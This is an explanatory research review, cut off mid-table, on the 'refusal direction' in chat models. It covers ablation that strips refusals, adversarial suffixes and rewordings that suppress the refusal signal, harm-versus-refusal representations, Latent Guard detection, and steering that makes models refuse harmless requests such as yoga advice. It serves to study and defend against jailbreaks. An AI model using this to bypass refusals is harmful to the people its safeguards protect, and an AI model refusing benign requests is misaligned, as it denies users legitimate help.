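# Whether changes of style move harmful requests away from the refusal direction in language models

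## What is a refusal direction, and what would it mean to move away from it?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations, and part of that training teaches it to decline harmful requests. Most chat models refuse when a user plainly asks for help with a crime. But a model that refuses a request phrased as a command may answer it when the user rephrases it as a question, gives it to a fictional character or writes it as verse. Researchers call a prompt that gets past refusal a jailbreak.

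Anyone who has a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while it processes a request. In many chat models, researchers have found a single direction in the space of these numbers, called the refusal direction, that is associated with refusal. Harmful requests lie farther along it than harmless ones, and pushing a harmless request along it makes the model refuse. Rewording a harmful request might therefore get a model to comply by moving the request away from this direction. But "away" has two geometrical meanings, and a request could move away while the model still represents it as harmful.

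### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (18 in the small model Gemma 2B, 80 in Llama-3 70B). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and in these models only from the token itself and earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list; each adds its output to it. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

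$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{1:i}^{(l)})\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})\big)$$

The running total $x$ is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. "Norm" is a rescaling step that is important below.

Software wraps each message to a chat model in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that open the user's turn, close it and open the assistant's turn. The markers after the request have no content of their own, but the model processes them just before it starts its answer. This gives two useful places to measure the model's activations: the instruction-end position, which is the last token of the request, and the response-start position, which is among the template tokens that follow. Attention lets both positions draw on the full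 request, but they have different roles. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that deleting the template tokens after the request significantly reduces refusals of harmful instructions, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

### Finding the direction and measuring along it

The usual method is difference in means. Researchers run a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones through the model, record the activation at one layer and one position, and subtract the averages:

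$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Averaging cancels out differences in topic between individual prompts and leaves what separates the two sets. But the plain harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses, so the subtraction alone can't show whether $r$ tracks harm or refusal. Some studies instead group prompts by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, subtracts the average over prompts the model answered from the average over prompts it refused.

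Given a unit direction $\hat{r}$, there are two common ways to report how strongly an activation expresses it. The projection is the amount of the activation that lies along the direction. The cosine similarity divides that amount by the activation's total length, so that only the angle counts:

$$\text{projection} = \hat{r}^{\top}x, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\hat{r}^{\top}x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

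Both are readings. A high reading on refused requests could be a by-product of refusal with no part in producing it, and to find out, researchers have to interfere. Steering adds some of the direction during a run, with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and ablation takes out whatever lies along it:

$$\text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha\hat{r}, \qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{r}$$

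If refusals vanish under ablation, the behaviour depended on the direction. If they appear under steering, the direction is enough to bring them about.

### The founding result

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 chat models with public weights. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each model, the team computed the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every template token after the request, which gave one candidate direction per layer and position.

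They then tested the candidates on a smaller, separate set of prompts and chose the direction that reduced refusal most when ablated, provided that adding it induced refusal and ablating it barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might encode little more than the first word of the apology. In Llama-3 8B, the chosen direction came from layer 12 of 32, at the fifth token from the end. In Qwen 72B, it came from layer 62 of 80, at the last token.

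To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ablated it at every layer and token while the models processed 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Refusal rates dropped across the models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. The two scores differ because a response can omit the stock phrases and still be harmless. To test whether the direction is sufficient, they added it while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing those. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to give three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

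Ablation removes something fairly specific and leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than one per cent on average, and only TruthfulQA showed a consistent drop. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where one might expect safety training to affect the answers anyway.

The paper acknowledges that it's unclear what the refusal direction represents. It could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. In an appendix, the team examined the base versions of four models, which have not had chat training and do not refuse harmful requests. Harmful prompts already had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction in these base models, while harmless prompts had a low one. Since the direction exists before the models learn to refuse, it is unlikely to have started as a signal to refuse. The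 team's interpretation is that safety training repurposed a representation the model already had, which seems right. The name "refusal direction" therefore best describes what the direction does in a chat model. Zhao and colleagues have since identified a separate harmfulness direction.

The scope has also narrowed in other ways. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) is one of several papers that find more than one refusal direction. The 13 models answer immediately, whereas many newer ones write out their reasoning first. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that refusal in these newer models depends jointly on the activations and the written reasoning, and that steering works less well when the reasoning stays fixed.

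### The first prompt shown to suppress it

The 2024 study also found that an adversarial suffix, a type of jailbreak, weakened this signal. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish to a human reader, that a search algorithm finds and that stops a model from refusing when added to the end of a request. Arditi and colleagues took one suffix that worked across many requests on Qwen 1.8B and 128 harmful instructions that this model refuses. They ran each instruction alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the cosine with the refusal direction was high both for the instructions alone and for those with random strings. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

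The team traced part of the drop to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction contributed far less once the suffix was added, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. This is stronger evidence than the cosine curve because it measures what particular components add along the direction, and that figure doesn't fall when the activation grows in other directions. Other components contribute too. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts 25 earlier contributions that sum to the activation entering layer 12 (the initial embedding, plus attention and MLP in each of twelve layers), and reports that a subset of these is enough to reproduce the effect of steering.

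This result comes from one model and one suffix, and the suffix is a string of gibberish, which is very different from a change of style. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a marked decline in cosine similarity with the refusal direction for adversarial prompts more generally, but does not break it down by component in the same way.

### What counts as a change of style

A surface style shift is a change in how a request is worded or framed that is supposed to leave what it asks for unchanged. Very few shifts change only the wording. Turning a command into a question changthe vocabulary, length and word order, and usually the apparent purpose too. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), a linguistic study of what people type to chat models, gives the example of "How do you say this in French", which can't be shortened to "in French" because the question form shows that the speaker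 wants to know something rather than have something translated.

Studies of jailbreaks also have difficulty changing style without changing meaning. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and inspected samples of each by hand to keep the wording correct. But one of the things they varied was grammatical mood, which by their own definition "conveys the communicative intent". Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, recast harmful requests in eleven tones, from flattering to fearful. They describe this as working at the surface without altering meaning, but they also argue that tone shifts perceived intent. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if a frightened tone makes the asker sound like a possible victim, some of the meaning has changed, and a human reader might respond differently too.

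Changes of script come closest to the ideal. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) compares Hindi requests in their native Devanagari script with the same requests in ITRANS, a fixed transcription into Latin characters. The mapping is exact, so both versions contain the same information, but the model receives entirely different tokens, perhaps in an arrangement it has rarely seen.

No rewording changes only style, so the better experiments control for the other changes. The suffix experiment used random strings to control for added length. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) go further by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They put both inside the same role-play framing and measure the difference between the two, which cancels anything the framing adds equally to both.

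### Two ways to move away

An example with a three-dimensional activation space shows why the choice of measure matters. The refusal direction is the first axis, $\hat{r} = (1, 0, 0)$. The second coordinate represents the topic of the request, and the third represents whatever a new wording adds, such as metre or a fictional setting.

| Request | Activation | Length | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
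| Plain | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Reworded, much added | (4, 3, 12) | 13 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Reworded, refusal part weaker | (1, 3, 0) | 3.16 | 1 | 0.32 |

The first rewording, (4, 3, 12), leaves the refusal component unchanged and adds a large component in another direction. The second, (1, 3, 0), removes three quarters of the refusal component and adds nothing. Their cosines with the refusal direction are nearly identical, so measured by cosine alone, both rewordings moved the request away from that direction by about the same amount, even though the first didn't change the projection at all. The two also need different amounts of steering to bring the cosine back to 0.80. Adding 3 along the first axis restores the plain request from the second rewording, but the first rewording needs about 12.5.

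It's tempting to conclude that projection is the honest measure and that cosine exaggerates. That would be too quick, because of the Norm step. As Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all rescale the activation before every attention and MLP block, using a formula called RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \odot g, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{j} x_j^2}$$

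Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $g$ is a fixed list of weights, one per dimension. Leaving $g$ aside, every activation comes out with the same length, and its component along the refusal direction is the cosine times $\sqrt{d}$. In the example, the refusal component that reaches the next block is 1.39 for the plain request, 0.53 for the one with added material and 0.55 for the one that lost its refusal part. The next block receives almost equally weak signals in the two reworded cases, so lengthening an activation in other directions can dilute the refusal signal even when none of it has been removed. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes the general point that computation in such models depends far more on an activation's direction than on its scale.

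Some evidence suggests that activations encode content in their angle rather than their length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers on activations from seven models to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the angle did about as well as those given the full activation, and classifiers given only the length were near chance. None of these concepts is refusal, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy.

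*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that activation lengths at a given layer vary little, so the example's jump from 5 to 13 is exaggerated. Aparin and Gaintseva find the same for Llama and Qwen in the middle and later layers, but much more variation in Gemma. Where length hardly varies, the projection and the cosine have to rise and fall together. If the length stays at 5 and a third component of 4 is added, the original (4, 3) shrinks to (2.4, 1.8), so the projection falls from 4 to 2.4 and the cosine from 0.8 to 0.48. In Gemma models the two measures can change differently, so it matters which one a study reports. Klerings and colleagues, who work with Gemma-2 2B, define their refusal signal as a projection, while the suffix experiment and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* both report cosine.

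### Two accounts of a weak signal

Suppose a reworded request produces a weak refusal signal at the start of the answer. Klerings and colleagues ask whether the model is then incapable of detecting harm in the new form or "just fails to react accordingly". On the recognition-failure account, the model doesn't refuse because it no longer represents the request as harmful. On the disconnection account, the model still represents the harm, but this doesn't produce a refusal. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) makes the same distinction for content guards, the separate models that screen messages for harmful material.

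Both accounts predict a weak refusal signal at the response-start position, so a measurement there, such as the cosine in the suffix experiment, can show that the signal fell but not why. Their predictions differ at the instruction-end position, the last token of the request. If recognition has failed, the harm signal should already be low there, and reworded harmful requests should look like harmless ones. If the fault is a disconnection, the harm signal should be about as strong there as for the plain request, and the weakening should appear only afterwards.

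Zhao and colleagues give a reason to expect this difference between the two positions. They found that, with plainly worded requests, activations at the earlier position group by whether the request is harmful, and activations at the later position group by whether the model goes on to refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues call the disconnection pattern in role-play "safety-relay attenuation", meaning that the contrast between harmful and harmless requests remains at the request but weakens where the answer begins.

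The accounts also differ over what should restore refusal. If the model has stopped representing the harm, adding that representation back at the request should work. If the model still represents the harm, adding more of the representation may do little, and the intervention has to come later, at the response-start tokens or in whatever links the two positions. The choice of training remedy also depends on whether the model still represents the harm. Bin Safi notes that if safety training is tied to a script, training on more scripts should fix the gap, but that this does nothing for a model that can't read the request.

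A rewording could partly reduce the harm signal and also weaken its link to refusal. A low reading at the instruction-end position is harder to interpret than a high one, because researchers usually fit their instruments on plainly worded requests, and instruments fitted this way may miss harm that the model represents differently. *Unread or Unenforced?* reports the result for genuine ciphers as unmeasured and doesn't treat a blank reading as proof that the guard decoded nothing.

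## Does a model represent harm separately from the decision to refuse?

The disconnection account requires a model to have separate signals for harm and refusal, and the harm signal must be able to stay strong while the refusal signal weakens. Most of the evidence for this comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, in which Jiachen Zhao and four co-authors studied the chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Harm and refusal nearly always coincide in plain requests, so the team looked at the models' mistakes.

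### Where the mistakes fall

Zhao and colleagues collected plainly worded requests, with no jailbreaks among them, and built two reference clusters from the cases the model got right: harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it accepted. They then asked which cluster the wrong cases lie closer to. If $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation of the refused harmful requests at some layer and position, and $\mu^{-}$ the average for the accepted harmless ones, a request with activation $x$ gets the score

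$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu^{+}) - \cos(x, \mu^{-})$$

which is positive when the request lies closer to the refused harmful cluster. A harmful request that the model accepted should score positive if the activations group by harm, and negative if they group by behaviour. For a harmless request that the model refused, the predictions are the other way round.

The team took these readings at the last token of the request (the instruction-end position) and the last template token (the response-start position). The whole request is available at both positions, so a difference between them can't be due to one having more of the request to draw on. At the instruction-end position, accepted harmful requests lay closer to the refused harmful cluster, and refused harmless requests lay closer to the accepted harmless cluster, so requests were grouped by harmfulness. At the response-start position, the pattern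 reversed, and requests were grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. The team also tested neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness in every model.

Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the response-start result. The activations there might still encode harm, and the model might have misclassified these requests, accepting a harmful one because it represented the request as harmless by that point. Clustering alone can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

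The way the original study grouped requests is also a problem. It decided which requests counted as accepted at the instruction-end position by running them without the template tokens that follow. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated this on 18 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* and found that removing the template mostly makes the output incoherent and doesn't increase compliance. For Llama-3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share the model had really complied with fell from 88 to 10 per cent. This also weakens the earlier inference that refusal forms at the template tokens because refusals drop without them.

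The difference between the positions survives a stricter test, though. Mishra and colleagues kept the full template and ran 1,048 prompts through 15 newer models. Their test uses the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. Take two models, A and B, and only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that A's harm score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Then compute

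$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose both scores reflect only how harmful a prompt looks, and rank the prompts identically. The two models made opposite decisions on these prompts, so if the ranking matches A's refusals 70 per cent of the time, it matches B's 30 per cent of the time, and $\Pi$ is zero. $\Pi$ rises above zero only if each model's score follows that model's own decision.

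The median $\Pi$ over pairs of models was 0.04 at the instruction-end position and 0.23 at the response-start position. It was 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply opens with a typical refusal word, which is about as direct a measure of the decision as one can get. At the response-start position, $\Pi$ was at most 0.01 in the first 30 per cent of layers and between 0.23 and 0.26 in the last 30 per cent. The decision therefore becomes readable at the template tokens as the later layers process them, much as Zhao and colleagues proposed.

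It's less certain that the instruction-end reading is purely about harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at that position in each of 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the prompts' projections onto the direction depended largely on the instruction's last token. A difference in means picks up anything that differs between its two sets of prompts, including their last words and punctuation. After a correction for the ending, the projections still agreed well between models trained by the same recipe (a mean correlation of 0.74), so something stable remains, but this doesn't establish that it is harm. The dependence on the last token matters for changes of style because turning a command into a question usually changes that token.

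### What "belief" means in this work

When Zhao and colleagues write that a model "internally believes" a request is harmful, they mean only that the activation at the instruction-end position falls in the harmful cluster. The "belief of refusal" is defined similarly from the activation at the response-start position. They use the size of $s(x)$ as the strength of the belief.

"Harmful" here describes which examples a request resembles more. It does not indicate whether the model would call the request harmful if asked, or would act on the harm. Since there are only two clusters, every request is assigned to one of them, even if it resembles neither. A request with cosines of 0.80 and 0.30 to the two averages counts as harmful, and so does one with 0.12 and 0.10, though the second request's score, the difference between its cosines, is only 0.02 and could easily be noise.

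The clusters also depend on the examples used to form them. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. An average over many categories may therefore give a weak reading for an unusual kind of harmful request, however it is worded.

### The reply inversion task

The harmfulness direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the instruction-end position. The refusal direction comes from the response-start position. *HARC* (2026), which proposes coupling the two directions in training, extracts them in the same way. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between them is about 0.1 in Llama 2, so they are nearly perpendicular.

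Steering a harmless request along either direction makes all three models refuse it. We would expect this if the harmfulness direction represents harm and harm leads to refusal, but also if both directions are just different ways of triggering refusal. To tell these explanations apart, the team needed a situation in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce different words.

The reply inversion task tests whether a direction represents harm or refusal. It adds the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to a request, and the model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, in which harmful requests get a negative reply and harmless ones get a positive reply. Adding a direction that represents harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", while adding one that represents refusal should push it towards "No".

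Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a request to make a cake and a plainly harmful request:

| Request | Steering | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Add refusal direction | No |

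Steering with the harmfulness direction makes a model decline an ordinary request for a cake recipe and answer "Certainly" when asked whether the cake could cause harm. A direction that only promoted refusal words couldn't do both. When the model is asked the same question about a harmful request, steering with the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what adding a representation of harm should do. This result is more informative than the one for the cake, where the answer is "No" before and after steering, as it would be if the refusal direction had no effect.

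The harmfulness result has held up only partly. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a version of the task on newer models. Adding the harm direction flipped 33 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's replies. It also flipped 23 per cent of Llama-3.1 8B's replies at first, but a rerun matched the steering strength and used a random direction as a control. In that rerun, the harm direction flipped none of the replies and pushed them towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. The separation in the activations looks more general. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it answers, the harm reading cleanly separates harmful from harmless requests and has a cosine of only 0.16 with the later refusal reading.

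Reblitz-Richardson also tested how much the refusal signal depends on the harm signal, since separate signals can still be closely linked. The experiment used activation patching on OLMo-3 7B, with 42 pairs of matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements. It swapped part of the activations between the two requests in each pair and measured how much of the effect of a full swap this reproduced. Swapping only the harm direction reproduced 33 per cent of the effect on the refusal signal. Swapping 16 directions that represent moral content more broadly reproduced 24 per cent of the effect on the refusal signal and 66 per cent of the effect on the model's moral judgement. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on harm and on little other moral content, although 42 pairs are too few to measure the difference between the two refusal percentages precisely. In Llama-3.1 8B, refusal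 depended on a much wider range of moral content, so the link probably differs between model families.

### How shallow is the refusal signal?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction tends to produce refusals directly, without reversing the model's judgement of harm. In their online summary, they call its content "shallow refusal signals". A reader of that summary objected that the meaning of "refusal" changes between experiments. In the ordinary steering experiments, the refusal rate is the share of replies that contain stock phrases such as "Sorry", while in the inversion task it is the share of replies that are "No". But a model that answers "No" to a question about harm has not refused to answer it, so perhaps the inversion task shows that the refusal direction failed to cause a refusal.

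The authors confirmed that the refusal rate in the inversion task is the rate at which the model answers "No". They replied that the "refusal direction" is named mainly for its effect, making the model produce words that express refusal in the given context, and that this may well be shallower than what the reader had in mind. They said it is worth asking whether models have a higher-level concept of declining at all. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". The authors expected mixed results: the model might ignore the question and decline, or say something close to "No".

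The objection seems right to me as a point about the word, and it exposes a bigger difficulty with the inference.

If the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No", then a "No" is no longer reliable evidence of how the model represents the request. The model's judgement of harm for the steered cake request might have changed while the push towards "No" hid the change, so the task can't show that steering along the refusal direction leaves that judgement unchanged. Neutral answers, such as the letters A and B, would have made a better test because neither letter resembles an acceptance or a refusal.

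The two directions still have opposite effects on the same question, so the refusal direction isn't just another measure of harm. The results of Mishra and colleagues also support calling the refusal direction "shallow", in the sense of close to the output. On a set of reworded prompts, refusal directions at the response-start position followed each model's own decision almost as closely as the probability of a refusal word did ($\Pi$ was 0.44 to 0.48 for the directions and 0.49 for the probability).

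There is less support for "shallow" in the sense of a mere preference for certain words. When Gemma 7B was steered to refuse a request about yoga, it gave danger as the reason rather than only apologizing. But a response that begins with a refusal has to continue with some reason, and danger is the usual one. Neither experiment separates a general tendency to decline from a tendency to start with particular words.

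### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues applied the same two readings to jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion (which surrounds the request with an argument for answering it) or prompt templates. The refusal score was negative overall, so at the response-start position these prompts resembled harmless requests that the model accepts. The harmfulness score stayed large for some of the jailbreaks, and only those fit the pattern that the disconnection account predicts.

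How much the harm signal weakens is less clear. In July 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote that certain jailbreaks reduce refusal signals without "reversing" the belief of harmfulness. In the later conference abstract, they changed "reversing" to "suppressing". The earlier claim is weaker and safer, since the harmfulness score can drop a long way and still be positive.

A high harm score can also come from the style of the jailbreak. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on instruction-end activations and set its threshold so that it rarely flagged ordinary harmless prompts. Among harmful prompts that the models had answered, it flagged 72 per cent of the persuasion prompts and 79 per cent of the jailbreak-style prompts, which agrees with the original finding. But it also flagged 35 per cent of harmless prompts that had jailbreak-style framing or violent-sounding words. Some high scores therefore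 reflect framing or wording rather than recognised harm. Ruling this out requires pairing harmful requests with harmless ones in the same style, as Chowdhury and colleagues did in their role-play study.

Fine-tuning provides cleaner evidence because the requests stay the same, so new wording can't distort the measurement. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This reversed the models' refusals but left the harm signal largely unchanged, which shows that a model can lose refusal and keep its representation of harm. The result isn't very surprising, since base models that have never learned to refuse already represent harmful and harmless prompts differently. However, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and a change of wording might work differently.

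### Latent Guard

If the harm signal survives when refusal fails, it could serve as an alarm. Zhao and colleagues built one, called Latent Guard, which needs no separate model. It averages the cluster score over all layers at the instruction-end position,

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(x_\ell, \mu_\ell^{+}\big) - \cos\big(x_\ell, \mu_\ell^{-}\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and layer 0 is the initial embedding, and it flags the request if the result is zero or more. The averages need only about 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The team compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta trained specifically to classify unsafe content, and found it comparable or better across different jailbreaks. The largest gap was on persuasion prompts for Qwen2, where Latent Guard was 75 per cent accurate and Llama Guard 3 was 17.8 per cent accurate.

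Those persuasion prompts were all successful jailbreaks, so accuracy here means the share of harmful prompts flagged, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. Mishra and colleagues included harmless prompts with similar framing when they rebuilt Latent Guard on 15 models and tested it on 2,248 reworded prompts. For the median model, the chance that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one was 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on more examples, reached 0.75. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.81 and beat the published version of Latent Guard on every model.

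Their results also help explain the 17.8 per cent. Persuasive framing barely changes how Llama Guard 3 ranks prompts, but it pushes most of them below the threshold for flagging. Of the requests Llama Guard 3 flags when they are put plainly, it flags only 11 per cent once they have the framing. By contrast, the framing made Latent Guard worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones in all 15 models, and more training data didn't fix this. On that evidence, persuasion weakens the harm signal as Latent Guard measures it, which a pure disconnection account would not predict.

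Mishra and colleagues then compared Latent Guard with the models' own refusals, with both allowed the same number of false alarms. The refusals caught 32 per cent of the harmful prompts and Latent Guard caught 23 per cent. Moving the same calculation to the response-start position raised Latent Guard's share to 44 per cent. At that position, however, it measures the model's decision to refuse, and much of the gain came from hedged or indirectly worded refusals that a search for stock phrases had missed. A detector that measures this decision is little help when the model is fully willing to answer. Each of the three models they examined closely answered between 366 and 568 harmful persuasion prompts that Latent Guard missed at both positions and Llama Guard 3 also missed.

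## Is refusal one direction or several?

The measurements so far treat the refusal signal as one number, which can mislead if refusal has several components. Suppose a model has two, A and B, and refuses when their sum exceeds 1. Plain harmful requests score 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B, and harmless requests score 0 on both. The difference in means then points along (0.8, 0.6).

| Request | A | B | Sum | Projection on difference in means | Outcome |
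|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.00 | Refuses |
| Reworded, A weaker | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.72 | Refuses |
| Reworded, B weaker | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.73 | Complies |

Both rewordings lower the projection by just over a quarter, but the model answers only one of them. Measuring A alone would be more misleading, because A nearly halves for the request that the model still refuses and doesn't change for the one it answers. So measuring one direction isn't enough to tell whether the refusal signal is gone or intact.

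### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal from four public datasets. Seven concern content, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four concern requests that don't work as tasks, because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks or treat the model as a person. For each category, the team computed a difference in means in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

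In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions ranged from 0.92 (hate speech and crimes) to −0.06 (incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous). Sampling noise can't explain the spread, since directions computed from different samples of one category had an average cosine of at least 0.97. The directions also form two clusters, which match the division between requests refused for their content and unworkable tasks.

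Steering made the directions look much more alike. At high strength, adding any one of them made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of harmful test prompts and 93 per cent of harmless ones. The paper concludes that they all act as a single control knob. But differences between the directions are hard to detect when the model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 38 per cent of harmless prompts when steered along the direction for incomplete requests and 82 per cent along the one for professional advice. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strength.

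The directions also change the reason the model gives for refusing. When the team steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all its refusals of harmful prompts cited its own limitations. When they steered it along the direction for incomplete requests, about three quarters of its replies treated the prompt as unclear. The pattern was less consistent in Llama and Qwen.

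### What ablation leaves behind

Ablation separates the categories more clearly. When the team ablated a direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma stopped refusing the test prompts about hate speech and crimes. Before the ablation, it had refused every prompt in the four unworkable-task categories. It still refused between 34 and 45 per cent of them afterwards, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

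The team also ablated each category's direction separately and tested the effect on prompts from all 11 categories. None removed more than about 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals, while a "mixed" direction removed 81 per cent. The main text says this mixed direction was computed from prompts sampled across all the categories, and treats the result as evidence of a shared core. But according to the appendix, the 81 per cent came from the best of five directions built from short questions that the model clearly refuses. The directions built by sampling evenly across categories removed 46 per cent on average and 74 per cent at best. The evidence for a shared core is therefore weaker than the main text presents it to be.

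In the appendix, ablating a direction computed from a curated set of prompts in WildGuardMix, one of the four datasets, removed 76 per cent of Gemma's refusals. Ablating the safety category's direction, computed from the same number of prompts in the same dataset, removed 2 per cent. Both sets consist of ordinary safety prompts, so ablating a direction can fail to remove refusals because of which prompts were used to compute it, even when the kind of refusal is the same.

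### Shared and specific features

To find out why different directions have similar effects, the team used sparse autoencoders. A model represents far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, so the concepts overlap in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to pull them apart. It converts an activation $x$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

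$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $f$ keeps only the stronger entries, and $d_j$ is the direction in activation space for feature $j$. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to capture a recognisable pattern. Researchers can switch a feature off by setting $z_j$ to zero, as *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) does to find features that drive refusal.

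*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* ranks features by how much more often they are active on harmful prompts the model refuses than on harmless ones it answers. Steering with the average direction of a category's top ten features again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. The team then compared the top 1,000 features for each of the 11 categories and found that between 878 and 893, depending on the layer, appeared in every list. The paper calls these a reusable core and describes a tail of features for particular styles or domains, such as legal disclaimers.

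Lists of 1,000 features may exaggerate the overlap. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, but only a small number are active on any one token, and the team read one token per prompt. If fewer than 1,000 features distinguish the two sets of prompts at that token, features with no difference fill the remaining places, and these could be the same in every list. A shared feature may also have more than one meaning. GPT-4, which the team used to label the features, gave one of them a label about harmful public messages on the combined data and a label about unsupported media on requests beyond the model's abilities.

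A refusal direction can also contain several features, only one of which has a causal effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this for a small model. The causal feature promotes the word "as" in English and Chinese, presumably as the start of "As an AI".

### Keeping the topic and changing the refusal

The 11 categories differ in both subject matter and kind of refusal, so their directions might reflect only topic. To test this, the team had a language model rewrite each category's 32 prompts to keep their topic but invite a different kind of refusal. They then computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts, steered Gemma along it and counted how many of 50 harmful prompts it now refused for the intended reason.

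| Original prompts | Reason the rewriting invites | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Model lacks the ability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety | Request is unclear | 14 | 11 |
| Safety | Medium is unsupported | 6 | 5 |
| Unclear request | Safety | 26 | 33 |
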